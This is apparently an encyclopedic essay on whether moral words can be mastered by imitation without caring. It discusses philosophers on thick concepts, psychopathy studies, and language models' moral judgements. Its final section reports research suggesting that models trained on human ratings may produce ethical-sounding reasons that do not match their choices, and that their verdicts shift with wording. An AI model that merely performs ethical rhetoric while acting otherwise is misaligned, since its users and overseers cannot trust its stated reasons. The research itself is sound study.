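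Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, agrees with McDowell that an outsider might be unable to master some words, but he concedes less than he seems to. He sees no reason to expect a unifying feature behind each of these words, and thinks people can use a word consistently without one. They should worry if they react differently to two cases and can't find any difference between them, but the things they react to needn't all be of one kind.

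However, according to Blomberg, Blackburn explicitly calls only "funny", "gross" and "divine" shapeless. He thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do have a shape. People call someone courageous for overcoming dangers that would daunt others, and children can learn a word like this more easily than a shapeless one. If he is right, McDowell's outsider would have more trouble following conversations about what is funny than most moral conversations.

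Blackburn also imagines people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not say it that way about Pavarotti, because he was too magnificent to despise. An outsider who knew only what everybody weighed would therefore wrongly expect them to sneer at him. But she would soon learn that these people make exceptions for those they admire, and she could use this to predict whom else they would spare. So even when an attitude determines whom a word applies to, an outsider can study the attitude without adopting it.

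### Whether evaluation has anything to do with it

Väyrynen doesn't dispute that an outsider might struggle with "cruel", but he doubts that this is because the word is evaluative. He counts "painful" as a descriptive word, yet it also seems impossible to say what all painful things have in common without relying on one's understanding of "painful". Philosophers have failed to define even "horse" and "red" in other terms. Someone has to understand these words to apply them to new cases, but she doesn't have to value the things they describe.

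He adds that the standard for many words shifts with the conversation. An old bumblebee is much younger than an old redwood, so anyone who ignored what people were talking about would find no pattern in the ages of things they called old. "Selfish" may be similar. Suppose an act counts as selfish in some conversation if the agent preferred a benefit for himself to one more than ten times as large for others. Then all the acts that count as selfish in that conversation share a plain feature, which someone can understand without disapproving of it. Some of Ingrid's mistakes could therefore come from not noticing which standard the villagers are using, and a villager who joined a conversation late could make the same mistakes.

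If Väyrynen is right, an outsider's mistakes in applying "cruel" wouldn't be evidence that she makes them because she doesn't care. His comparison with pain also suggests that people who have had the relevant experience can find it easier to apply even a purely descriptive word to new cases. A person who had never felt pain could learn that burns and broken bones are painful, but she would presumably be worse than others at guessing whether some new injury hurts.

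Some philosophers think thick concepts are irreducibly thick, meaning that nobody can analyse them into a description and a thin evaluation such as "good". Roberts sets out what this view commits them to, and argues that the outsider's failure isn't enough to establish it. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, for example, have proposed that to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, without specifying which. Ingrid could know that "just" means this and still be unable to say which distributions the villagers call just, until she found out which features they think make a distribution good. So outsiders could fail even if the concept can be analysed into two parts.

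According to Roberts, those who believe in irreducible thickness have to make stronger claims. Applied to tact, they are:

- Tactful acts have no shape that one could specify without evaluating, although one may be able to say roughly what sort of acts they are.
- The features of a tactful act make it tactful, which isn't the same as making it good in some way.
- Which features make an act tactful depends on the case, and one can find out only by evaluating it, because no rule settles this in advance.

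On this view, Ingrid couldn't find an ordinary feature that matched the word "tactful", because there isn't one. But Roberts also thinks that someone can judge an act to be tactful without judging it to be good or bad in any respect. A blackmailer, for example, might be very tactful about how he mentions the money. If judging an act to be tactful is an evaluation but not a form of approval, someone who has no wish to be tactful could presumably make that judgment too. So irreducible thickness wouldn't show that a person has to be moved by a norm before she can apply the words that go with it.

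### What would count against McDowell

If McDowell's argument is sound, copying will fail when the learner only matches the outward features of acts. Ingrid would go wrong about the whisky if she had only her list, but she wouldn't have to hate being paid back to get it right. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to imitation without curiosity than to imitation without caring, and it applies only to words that really are shapeless.

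Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of intuitions about imaginary outsiders, but researchers could test part of the dispute. They could give volunteers a list of acts, described neutrally, and mark the ones the villagers call rude with a nonsense word. They would tell half of the volunteers what the villagers mind about these acts. Then they would ask everyone about new cases, including some that look alike but that the villagers judge differently, such as the whisky and the roofer's wages. If the volunteers who weren't told did as well as the others, and as well as the villagers, this would count against McDowell.

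Some volunteers would work out the point for themselves, and McDowell could then say that they had begun to make sense of the villagers' concern, which is all he asked for. If he said this about everyone who succeeded, no result could count against him. So the researchers would need a separate test of whether a volunteer had grasped the point, such as asking why the villagers don't mind paying the roofer. Even then, success with one word wouldn't refute him, because he claims only that some words are shapeless. Failure wouldn't prove him right either, since the volunteers might have needed a longer list.

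Croom says that mastering moral concepts requires "a moral upbringing, moral eyes" and a moral purpose. This is a stronger claim than McDowell's, which required only an attempt to understand, and it would be easier to refute. Ingrid isn't a good test of it, because she had a moral upbringing elsewhere and minds many things the villagers also mind. A better test would be someone who had never minded hurting anybody. If he could tell as well as other people which new acts were cruel, Croom would be wrong.

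## People who know the rules and do not care: psychopathy

People with psychopathy come closest to never having minded hurting anybody. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of the condition, described patients who talked sensibly about right and wrong but kept lying to people and stealing from them. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) quotes a later remark that such people "know the words, but not the music".

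If people with psychopathy know moral rules but do not care about them, they have learned moral language from other people without acquiring the concern that usually goes with it. Philosophers have long argued about whether there could be an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements and is wholly unmoved by them, and studying people with psychopathy looks like a way to find out.

### How clinicians diagnose psychopathy

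Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare) devised. The clinician interviews the person, reads their medical and legal records, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. Some items concern feelings and dealings with others, such as shallow emotions, superficial charm and lack of remorse, while others concern how the person has lived, such as impulsiveness and bad behaviour in childhood.

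American researchers often count people as psychopathic if they score at least 30 on the PCL-R, while some European researchers use a lower threshold. Two people with the same score can be different. One may feel no remorse for a few carefully planned frauds, and the other may have been reckless since he was eight but feel bad about some of what he has done. Researchers who study students or the general public mostly use questionnaires instead, and few of their participants would count as psychopathic on the PCL-R.

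### Blair's hospital patients

The best-known experiment is in James Blair's "A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality" (1995). Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in secure psychiatric hospitals with ten other patients, using Turiel's test of whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. Some of his stories were about a child hitting another child or smashing a piano, and others were about a boy wearing a skirt or children talking in class.

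The comparison patients mostly made the usual distinction, but the psychopathic patients mostly didn't. The psychopathic patients said that talking in class would be wrong whatever the teacher said, whereas Blair had expected them to say that a teacher could permit hitting just as she could permit talking. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the comparison patients did when they explained why an act was wrong.

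Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports Blair's explanation that patients hoping for release wanted to show how seriously they now took every rule. On this view, they couldn't tell which rules a teacher could waive, so they played safe. But a patient who could tell might also have played safe. Another possibility Levy mentions is that these patients really did regard every rule as a moral one. Blair's results can't show which explanation is right, and ten patients is a very small sample.

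Blair also had a theory about why psychopathic people would fail the test. He thought that most children find another child's distress unpleasant, and so come to feel bad about acts that cause it. A child who doesn't react to distress wouldn't learn to feel bad about those acts. In *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, Blair and Morton (1995) reject the obvious alternative, that children learn morality by being punished and psychopathic children don't learn from punishment. They think research on child development has shown that moral upbringing doesn't work through punishment.

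### A test in which playing safe doesn't help

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts, told them that half the acts would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to say which ones. A prisoner who picked every act would misclassify half of them.

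The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they performed, but intelligence and some parts of the checklist did. According to Levy, prisoners who scored higher on the emotional items did worse. The researchers concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

Levy thinks even this result makes the prisoners look better than they are. Telling them that exactly half of the acts belonged in each group gave them a useful clue. More importantly, he thinks the new instructions asked the prisoners to predict what most people would think, whereas Blair had asked his patients what they themselves thought was wrong. Ingrid the ethnographer could make the same kind of prediction about her fishing village without agreeing with anybody there. Levy says nobody can know something without believing it, so a prisoner who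 only predicts other people's verdicts doesn't have moral knowledge.

This is a good objection to treating the test as proof of moral knowledge. But it doesn't show that the prisoners lacked it, because people who sincerely believed that hitting was wrong would have given the same answers. In the new test, a prisoner could no longer impress anyone by condemning everything, but he could still give the answers he thought the researchers wanted, which were the correct ones.

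Levy also describes an attempt to repeat Blair's study with young offenders. Those with high psychopathy scores could tell moral from conventional offences, but couldn't reliably use the idea that some acts stay wrong whatever an authority says. They may have learned which offences are classed as moral and which as conventional without understanding the purpose of the distinction.

### What they say about killing one to save five

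Most later studies have asked about moral dilemmas instead. In one standard dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, you can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most people are more willing to turn the trolley than to push the man. If people are reluctant to push him because the thought upsets them, people with blunted emotions should be more willing to do it.

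Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, put 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were less willing to harm someone with their own hands than at a distance, with no significant difference between the groups. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopathic offenders. The researchers conclude that normal emotions aren't necessary for judgements like these, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

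The title claims more than data from 14 psychopathic offenders can show. Eleven of the dilemmas involved harming somebody to help others. The psychopathic offenders were the group most willing to do so in eight of these, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. Those differences weren't statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one. Another problem is that the researchers asked "Would you do it?", and a man can say that he would push somebody off a bridge while thinking it wrong.

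Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students what was acceptable and what they would do. Students with more psychopathic traits gave different answers about what they would do, but not about what was acceptable. This fits the idea that such people know the rules but don't care about them, although possibly none of the students was close to a diagnosis.

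Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They counted it as a sign of abnormal moral judgement if someone was more willing to sacrifice one person for several, or gave less advanced reasons in tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In those tests, people say which considerations matter most when, for example, a man has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. The overall correlation with psychopathy was small, at .14 (95% confidence interval .06 to .22). Differences in psychopathy would account for about 2% of the differences in people's answers.

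A separate analysis of six studies covered a questionnaire about which concerns people treat as relevant to right and wrong.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice one person for several | .16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | .10 (not significant) |
| Concern about harm | −.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −.17 |
| Concern about purity | −.15 |
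| Concern about authority | −.14 |
| Concern about loyalty | −.07 (not significant) |

Even the overall figure of .14 may be too high, since the average was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones. The results also varied a lot between studies. Willingness to sacrifice one person for five is a strange measure of moral deficiency, because many utilitarian philosophers would also endorse the sacrifice after thinking hard about it.

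The largest correlation in the table is for how much people say harm matters to them. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) reports that, among 222 male offenders who filled in the same questionnaire, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but no less to the other concerns. This is roughly what one would expect of people who know the rules but care less about what some of them protect. However, none of these correlations is large, and the analysis left out the tests that separate moral from conventional rules.

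Some later research finds clearer differences. Researchers can estimate how much weight a person gives to consequences and to moral norms by varying the two separately across dilemmas. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* used this method with 443 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to norms. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about frightening people much more than judgements about physically hurting them. They argue that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for a victim's distress.

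That suggests a limit to what people can learn by copying. Everyone hears that they mustn't hit people, but nobody can list for a child every way to frighten someone. A person who has to rely on the rules he has heard may therefore judge hitting correctly but misjudge a remark such as "I know where your daughter goes to school".

### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Suppose Owen has learned every moral rule he knows by copying other people's verdicts. He has never cared about any of these rules. He sees a man punch a waiter and says, "That was wrong." Philosophers disagree about whether Owen has made a moral judgement.

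R. M. Hare would say that Owen is using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean only "the sort of thing people call wrong". What Owen says is still true, and he may well know it. But he knows a fact about other people's opinions, as Ingrid does when she writes down what her villagers call rude.

Michael Smith defends a similar answer in *The Moral Problem* with an analogy. A woman, blind from birth, has a device that lets her feel through her skin which surfaces reflect which kinds of light. She calls tomatoes red and grass green, and never makes a mistake. Some philosophers still deny that she has mastered colour words, because they think mastery requires being able to see colours in the right conditions. Smith points out that her accuracy can't settle whether she has mastered the words, since both sides accept it. He thinks Owen's accuracy likewise doesn't prove that Owen makes real moral judgements.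 Internalists think Owen would also have to be disposed to be moved by them.

Internalists have reasons for this view besides the analogy. If a friend told you with great conviction that eating meat was wrong and then ordered a steak without any reluctance, you would wonder whether she meant it. Also, when people change their minds about what is right, their motives tend to change to match. Smith's argument about fetishism starts from this observation.

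David Brink, the best-known defender of the amoralist, argues in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that the inverted-commas reply doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough. When people ask why they should care about morality, they seem to be asking about morality itself, not about what their neighbours call morality. Brink thinks we can imagine someone who believes that an act is wrong and remains unmoved. Like other externalists, he thinks that most people are moved by a desire separate from their moral beliefs. On his view, Owen believes that punching the waiter was wrong, and can know it if he learned it from people who knew.

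Hare's reply seems right about some imitators, but it can't cover all of them. Suppose Owen grows up among people who think it is fine to beat dogs. He has learned from them that it is wrong to make someone suffer for fun, and he notices that dogs suffer. He says his neighbours are mistaken and beating dogs is wrong, but he doesn't care. He can't mean that his neighbours call it wrong, because they don't. An internalist could say he means that it would be wrong by the principles people profess, but then "wrong" in inverted commas means something much closer to what everyone else means by it.

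Smith's analogy is also less helpful than it looks. The blind woman doesn't know what red looks like, but it is harder to say what fact about the punch Owen is missing if he knows that it hurt, that the waiter did nothing to deserve it, and that these are the reasons it was wrong. He lacks a response to those facts, and the two sides disagree about whether that response is part of making a moral judgement.

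Levy's position differs from both. He thinks psychopaths don't believe, in the ordinary sense of "believe", that causing distress is wrong, but he doesn't say that a moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it. He predicts that psychopaths would say they don't believe it if they had no reason to impress anyone. This prediction makes his view easier to test than Hare's.

### Why the studies don't settle it

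Internalism is compatible with a murderer knowing that murder is wrong, since greed or anger may have outweighed the motive his judgement gave him. A counterexample would be someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but has no motive at all against doing it. None of these studies measured that. The researchers recorded what participants said about imaginary cases, and inferred from participants' criminal convictions or personality scores that they didn't care.

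That inference is shaky because psychopathy comes in degrees. The psychopathic offenders in Cima's study scored about 27 out of 40 on average, so many of them may have felt a little reluctance that didn't stop them. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* pooled eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and found no overall relation between total psychopathy scores and how strongly people respond emotionally (a correlation of −.01). Total scores may hide differences among people with unusually shallow emotions, but a high score doesn't mean that someone feels nothing.

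Feelings may also be present without affecting decisions. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes research in which psychopathic people reacted normally to a threat when they were paying attention to it, but didn't seem to use emotional information in later decisions. The threats were to the participants themselves, so the research doesn't show that they would mind a threat to somebody else.

Smith has another reply, because his internalism applies only to rational people. A severely depressed charity worker may still think she ought to answer appeals for help but no longer feel moved to. Smith would say that depression has made her practically irrational, so she is no counterexample. He could say the same about psychopaths, with some grounds, since they are impulsive and many of them do themselves a good deal of harm. But then he has to accept that they make real moral judgements. On Smith's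 own theory, an unmoved person could therefore have moral knowledge, as long as that person was irrational.

It is also hard to know whether people mean what they say. Prisoners may give the answers that will get them released, and students may give the ones that make them look decent. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a study that found wider abnormalities in young offenders than others had found in adults. It suggests that adults may reason better, or may just have got better at saying what people want to hear. Someone who learns morality by copying would get better at both, so he would be especially hard to study.

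One way round this is to ask some people whether they personally find an act acceptable and others whether society would, as an online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* did. If people high in psychopathy know society's standards as well as anyone and reject them, they should differ from others only on the question about their own view. If they just don't know those standards, they should differ about equally on both questions. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right.

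People with more psychopathic traits seem to know a little less about what others condemn, and also to condemn some of it less themselves. This doesn't fit the slogan that psychopaths know but don't care. The second finding gives Levy some support, although the online survey participants were very different from the patients he has in mind. It also weakens the case for using psychopaths as examples of amoralists, since an amoralist is supposed to agree that the act is wrong.

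When psychopathic people do make mistakes, they may have learned badly for reasons unrelated to feeling. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54% of the differences in how well the prisoners sorted the acts. In Cima's study, the seven psychopathic offenders whose IQ was on record averaged about 82, and the psychopathic group had less schooling than the men without convictions. A boy who often misses school and doesn't listen in class will learn less about many things, including which rules a teacher can waive.

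Even if Blair is right that the missing feeling causes the mistakes, it may do so only by making morality harder to learn. A child who isn't upset when others cry has to learn some other way that pulling hair is different from talking in class, and may never learn it. But Blair's theory is compatible with his knowing it once someone has explained it to him. Similarly, a deaf child may learn to read later than other children, but he can still really read once he has learned.

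### How much a person can know without caring

The studies give fairly good evidence that people who care much less than others can learn which acts count as morally wrong, at least in familiar cases such as hitting. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as other prisoners, and the differences in Marshall's analysis were small. If telling right from wrong in such cases required strong emotional reactions, the differences should have been much bigger. The evidence is weaker for subtler wrongs, such as frightening someone, which people who learn by copying would probably find harder.

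There is less evidence that such people believe the acts are wrong, since someone who only knew what other people think could pass most of the tests. A better test would use cases where the people around the subject disagree with each other or are plainly mistaken, like the dog-beating in Owen's village. If the subject reached and defended his own conclusion about such a case, it would be hard to describe him as merely reporting other people's opinions.

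There is no good evidence of anyone who makes sincere moral judgements and is wholly unmoved by them. Brink may still be right that such a person is possible, and the case of the dogs suggests he is right, but his argument is about an imaginary person. These studies of offenders show at most that someone can know an act is wrong and care too little to stop himself.

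## Language models trained on what people say and do

Owen is an imaginary person who learned every moral rule he knows by copying other people's verdicts. Language models are a real example of learning by copying, since their developers begin by training them to do little else. The models can now discuss respect, cruelty and fairness sensibly and at length. People still dispute whether the models know anything about these things, and whether anything in them amounts to caring.

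### Copying as a training objective

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Most models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, an algorithm goes through a huge collection of writing and keeps adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the words that people in fact wrote. Over the whole collection, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

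Σ −log p(next word | context)

Each term is zero if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls.

Suppose the collection contains ten sentences that begin "At the door she". In nine of them the next word is "took", because the guest takes off her shoes, and in the tenth it is "left", because she leaves them on. With natural logarithms, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 scores 6.93 on these ten words. A model that gives "took" a probability of 0.99 scores 4.70, nearly all of it from the single "left". The best possible score is 3.25, which a model gets by giving "took" a probability of exactly 0.9. So the objective rewards a model for matching the proportions in which people write each word.

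Now suppose that three of the nine sentences describe Ann, who copies the other guests, three describe Beth, who wants her landlord's good opinion, and three describe Clara, who values respect for its own sake. The sentences are identical, so the best score is still 3.25. One model might reach a probability of 0.9 by tracking what guests usually do, and another by tracking what spares a host trouble. Both models get the same score in training, because the sum depends only on the probabilities.

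Other texts could separate the two models. Suppose that in one story the host is still parking the car and the flat is empty. Ann leaves her boots on, and Clara takes hers off. If the first model now gives "took" a probability of 0.2 and the second still gives it 0.9, the first predicts Ann better and the second predicts Clara better. A model can outperform both by using earlier details about the guest. Novels, diaries and letters of complaint are full of such details, so a model can learn a good deal about how people with different motives behave. But the training objective rewards predicting Ann as much as predicting Clara, and nothing in it makes either woman's motive the model's own.

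Developers then train the model further on judgements of its answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. In another, a model compares the answers using written principles. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, point out that both methods reward answers that sound ethically appropriate, whether or not the model has absorbed the principles it cites. This is closer to Beth's situation than to Ann's, since the reward depends on making a good impression. Still, the reward doesn't determine the motive, since MacIntyre's pupil, who played chess for candy, might have come to love the game.

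### From Delphi to the facsimile problem

In 2021, a team led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Delphi directly on about 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Members of the public could type in a situation and get a short verdict.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) grant that Delphi modelled common moral intuitions effectively, but they don't think it was morally competent. They compare it to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so it wouldn't be good at mathematics. They also cite a 2022 study in which language models beat people on collections of ethical questions but made mistakes that people rarely make. In that study, rewording a question without changing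 its moral content could reverse a model's verdict.

The inverted-commas reply applies naturally to Delphi's verdicts. If Delphi classed an act as "wrong", the safest interpretation was that people like those who supplied the judgements it was trained on would call the act wrong. A reader could still learn something true about the act from the verdict, as one can from a friend who repeats gossip.

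Later models also produce reasons, which makes them harder to assess. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. Aristotle's schoolboy raises the same problem when he copies a perfect Latin sentence from the board. A teacher can test him with a new sentence, but it is hard to find a moral question that is new to a model. People have discussed the trolley problem and its variants for decades, for example, and much of that discussion is in the models' training data.

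Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the morally relevant reasons. They recommend testing a model both by trying to make it fail and by looking for positive signs of competence.

Until recently, researchers mostly measured performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. The survey found only one paper that gave models raw information and required them to pick out the morally relevant details.

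### Cases with the relevant facts buried

If a test question begins "Tom stole from his grandmother", its writer has already picked out what matters morally. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this helps language models.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave 12 cases from published collections to six language models and to members of the public. The models and people had to pick out the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and state what other information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told that some came from models. The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection. These cases avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also answered this time, and 586 people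 judged the answers.

The table shows how often a judge can be expected to prefer each model's answer to one from a member of the public when asked which better identified the morally relevant features. The percentages are calculated from the published estimates.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with features buried |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
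| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse at noticing what mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighing it. Once they had picked out some features, all six did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

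One would expect this of a learner that depends on words such as "stole". But the differences are small, since even the worst result means that judges would prefer the model's answer about four times in ten. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers, written by different people in each experiment, so better human answers in the second could explain some of the models' decline. The philosophers did no better than the public, which suggests either that expertise doesn't help with such cases or that these judges couldn't recognise it. Developers have since replaced all six models, and nobody seems to have repeated the second experiment with newer ones.

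Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since argued that the general pessimism about models went too far. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test that scores models' discussions of moral dilemmas against checklists that philosophers wrote. Leading models had covered only about 60 to 75% of what was on the checklists. Zhu and Lazar objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks, because a good essay on a dilemma doesn't mention every consideration that might go on a checklist.

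They therefore asked models to write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points and added many that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar then found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's own rule against being too specific. When they had these criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. In a blog post about its own small test, RIET Lab likewise attributes much of twelve models' poor performance to the answer format and how the lab had framed the task.

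Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too low. It is less clear what the new scores measure. Models did most of the matching, rewriting and marking, and one model with only about 3 billion parameters produced checklists that covered 81% of the philosophers' points. Moral knowledge may be easy to acquire from text, or many of the points, such as considering everyone affected, may suit almost any dilemma. A learner could list such points without understanding the particular dilemma.

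Their results also don't conflict with those of Kilov and colleagues. MoReBench explicitly presents its cases as dilemmas, and Zhu and Lazar say that a model could do well on it and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters. The leading models they tested now have successors.

### When only the wording changes

A learner who judges an act by its morally relevant features should reach the same verdict however the act is described. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. It is told to wait for legal approval, but the evidence suggests that waiting will do harm. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned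 one down because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial service wants a direct answer about data policies, but the instructions favour sending a link.

The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, rising for example from a small extra fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each combination 100 times. They treated neither choice as correct in these versions, and checked whether a model chose consistently. Other versions added information that settled what to do, for example that a manager had given permission to stop the leak. Several models often failed to make the right choice in those versions.

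Rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. But the choices also depended on the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when it cost little more, and 2% of the time when it would take half the pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the choices moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, or hardly moved at all.

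The 99 points come from the worst level for the worst model, and three scenarios are very few. Even so, a person whose decision about a poisoned nature reserve depended on how the memo was phrased would seem to lack what Aristotle called a firm character. Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations, and their data fit both. The models may have a settled way of deciding, which the wording partly obscures, or they may only be responding to the wording.

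*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports similar instability in a simpler task. The researchers gave five models pairs of wrongs, such as a betrayal and an act of cruelty, and asked which was worse. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two options changed how the model ranked the kinds of wrong, or whether its answers formed a ranking at all. People's moral choices also depend somewhat on order, and the researchers took each model's first word as its answer, which gave it no chance to work through the question. When they averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a neat and very human set of priorities. But for the three of these that the researchers discuss individually, the average ranking matched none of the separate sets of choices behind it.

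### Stated reasons and actual choices

Beth says the right things about respect but leaves her boots on when the host is out. Several studies have looked for a similar gap between what language models say and what they do.

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had other models classify the answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86% of the answers fell into the two highest stages, where people appeal to abstract principles, compared with perhaps 20% of human answers. The stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers thought belonged to a lower stage, a mismatch the researchers call "moral decoupling". They suggest that the models have picked up the rhetoric of mature moral thought without the development that normally leads to it, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

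The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the name implies. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, and thought that someone at any stage might decide either for or against stealing the drug. So it isn't obvious that a choice can belong to a lower stage than the reasons for it. For most of the models, reasons and choices were consistent. And a system trained on a lot of philosophy might well write like a philosopher without first going through the earlier stages.

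In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence. The models and people then chose what to do in situations drawn from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, where each option reflected a different value. The values that the models endorsed in the questionnaire correlated only weakly with the ones behind their choices, at about 0.3, compared with about 0.4 for people. These results therefore can't show that models, unlike people, are merely saying the right things.

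Huang and colleagues call the choices "enacted" values, but in both parts of the study the models and the people only answered questions. The models' answers about the situations also agreed almost perfectly with one another, while people's answers varied enormously, which is a reason to doubt that ten models give ten independent pieces of evidence. Most of the models in this study and in that of Kasat and colleagues are now out of date.

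### Looking inside the models

Researchers can examine a language model's calculations, at least if its developer publishes the parameters, and can remove part of the model to see what changes. They can't do the same with a guest to find out why she took off her shoes.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this with 14 fairly small models. They first used a set of moral phrases to locate the components in each model that changed its moral answers. Then they wrote new pairs of phrases that differed in only a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence.

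On the new pairs, removing the components the researchers had located weakened the models' verdicts about rudeness and recklessness just as much as their verdicts about cruelty, by a fifth to a quarter for moral and non-moral norms alike. But the models could distinguish the kinds of norm. When the researchers asked what a phrase was a matter of, each model gave the highest probability to the human annotators' choice of standard 81 to 92% of the time.

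This recalls the test in which children say that a teacher can permit talking but not hair-pulling. The models seem to contain the information that hair-pulling is a moral matter and talking isn't, although they use the same machinery to judge both. People may also judge with one general capacity, so the shared machinery doesn't show that the models' judgements are less moral than ours. Still, it means nobody has found a part of these models that deals only with right and wrong.

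In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three models that had not been trained on human feedback. He looked for patterns in their internal activity that separate sentences about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty from neutral ones. The six patterns were distinct but had something in common, which a comparable set of non-moral concepts lacked. They also appeared early in training. So a model can learn to distinguish unfairness from disloyalty just by being trained to predict text.

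But finding such a pattern shows only that the model contains the information, not that it uses it. Liga and colleagues went further by showing that removing components changed the model's verdicts, but these were verbal verdicts on imaginary acts. Neither study links these patterns to what a model does when carrying out a task. The models were also small, and the largest ones may be organised differently.

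### Whether models refute the argument about outsiders

Language models look like a counterexample to McDowell's doubt that an outsider could extend some evaluative words to new cases without trying to see why people group those cases together. The models routinely extend "rude" and "cruel" to new cases, yet as far as anyone can show, they don't mind rudeness or cruelty.

A language model isn't quite in that outsider's position. She had only a list of acts and the features she could describe without evaluating them, whereas a model learns from text in which people complain about rudeness, defend themselves against the charge and explain what upset them. It is more like Ingrid after a year in which every villager has told her everything they have ever resented. Williams thought an observer could follow a community's use of a word by grasping its point in imagination. Perhaps a model has something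 that serves the same purpose, or perhaps so many explanations make imagination unnecessary.

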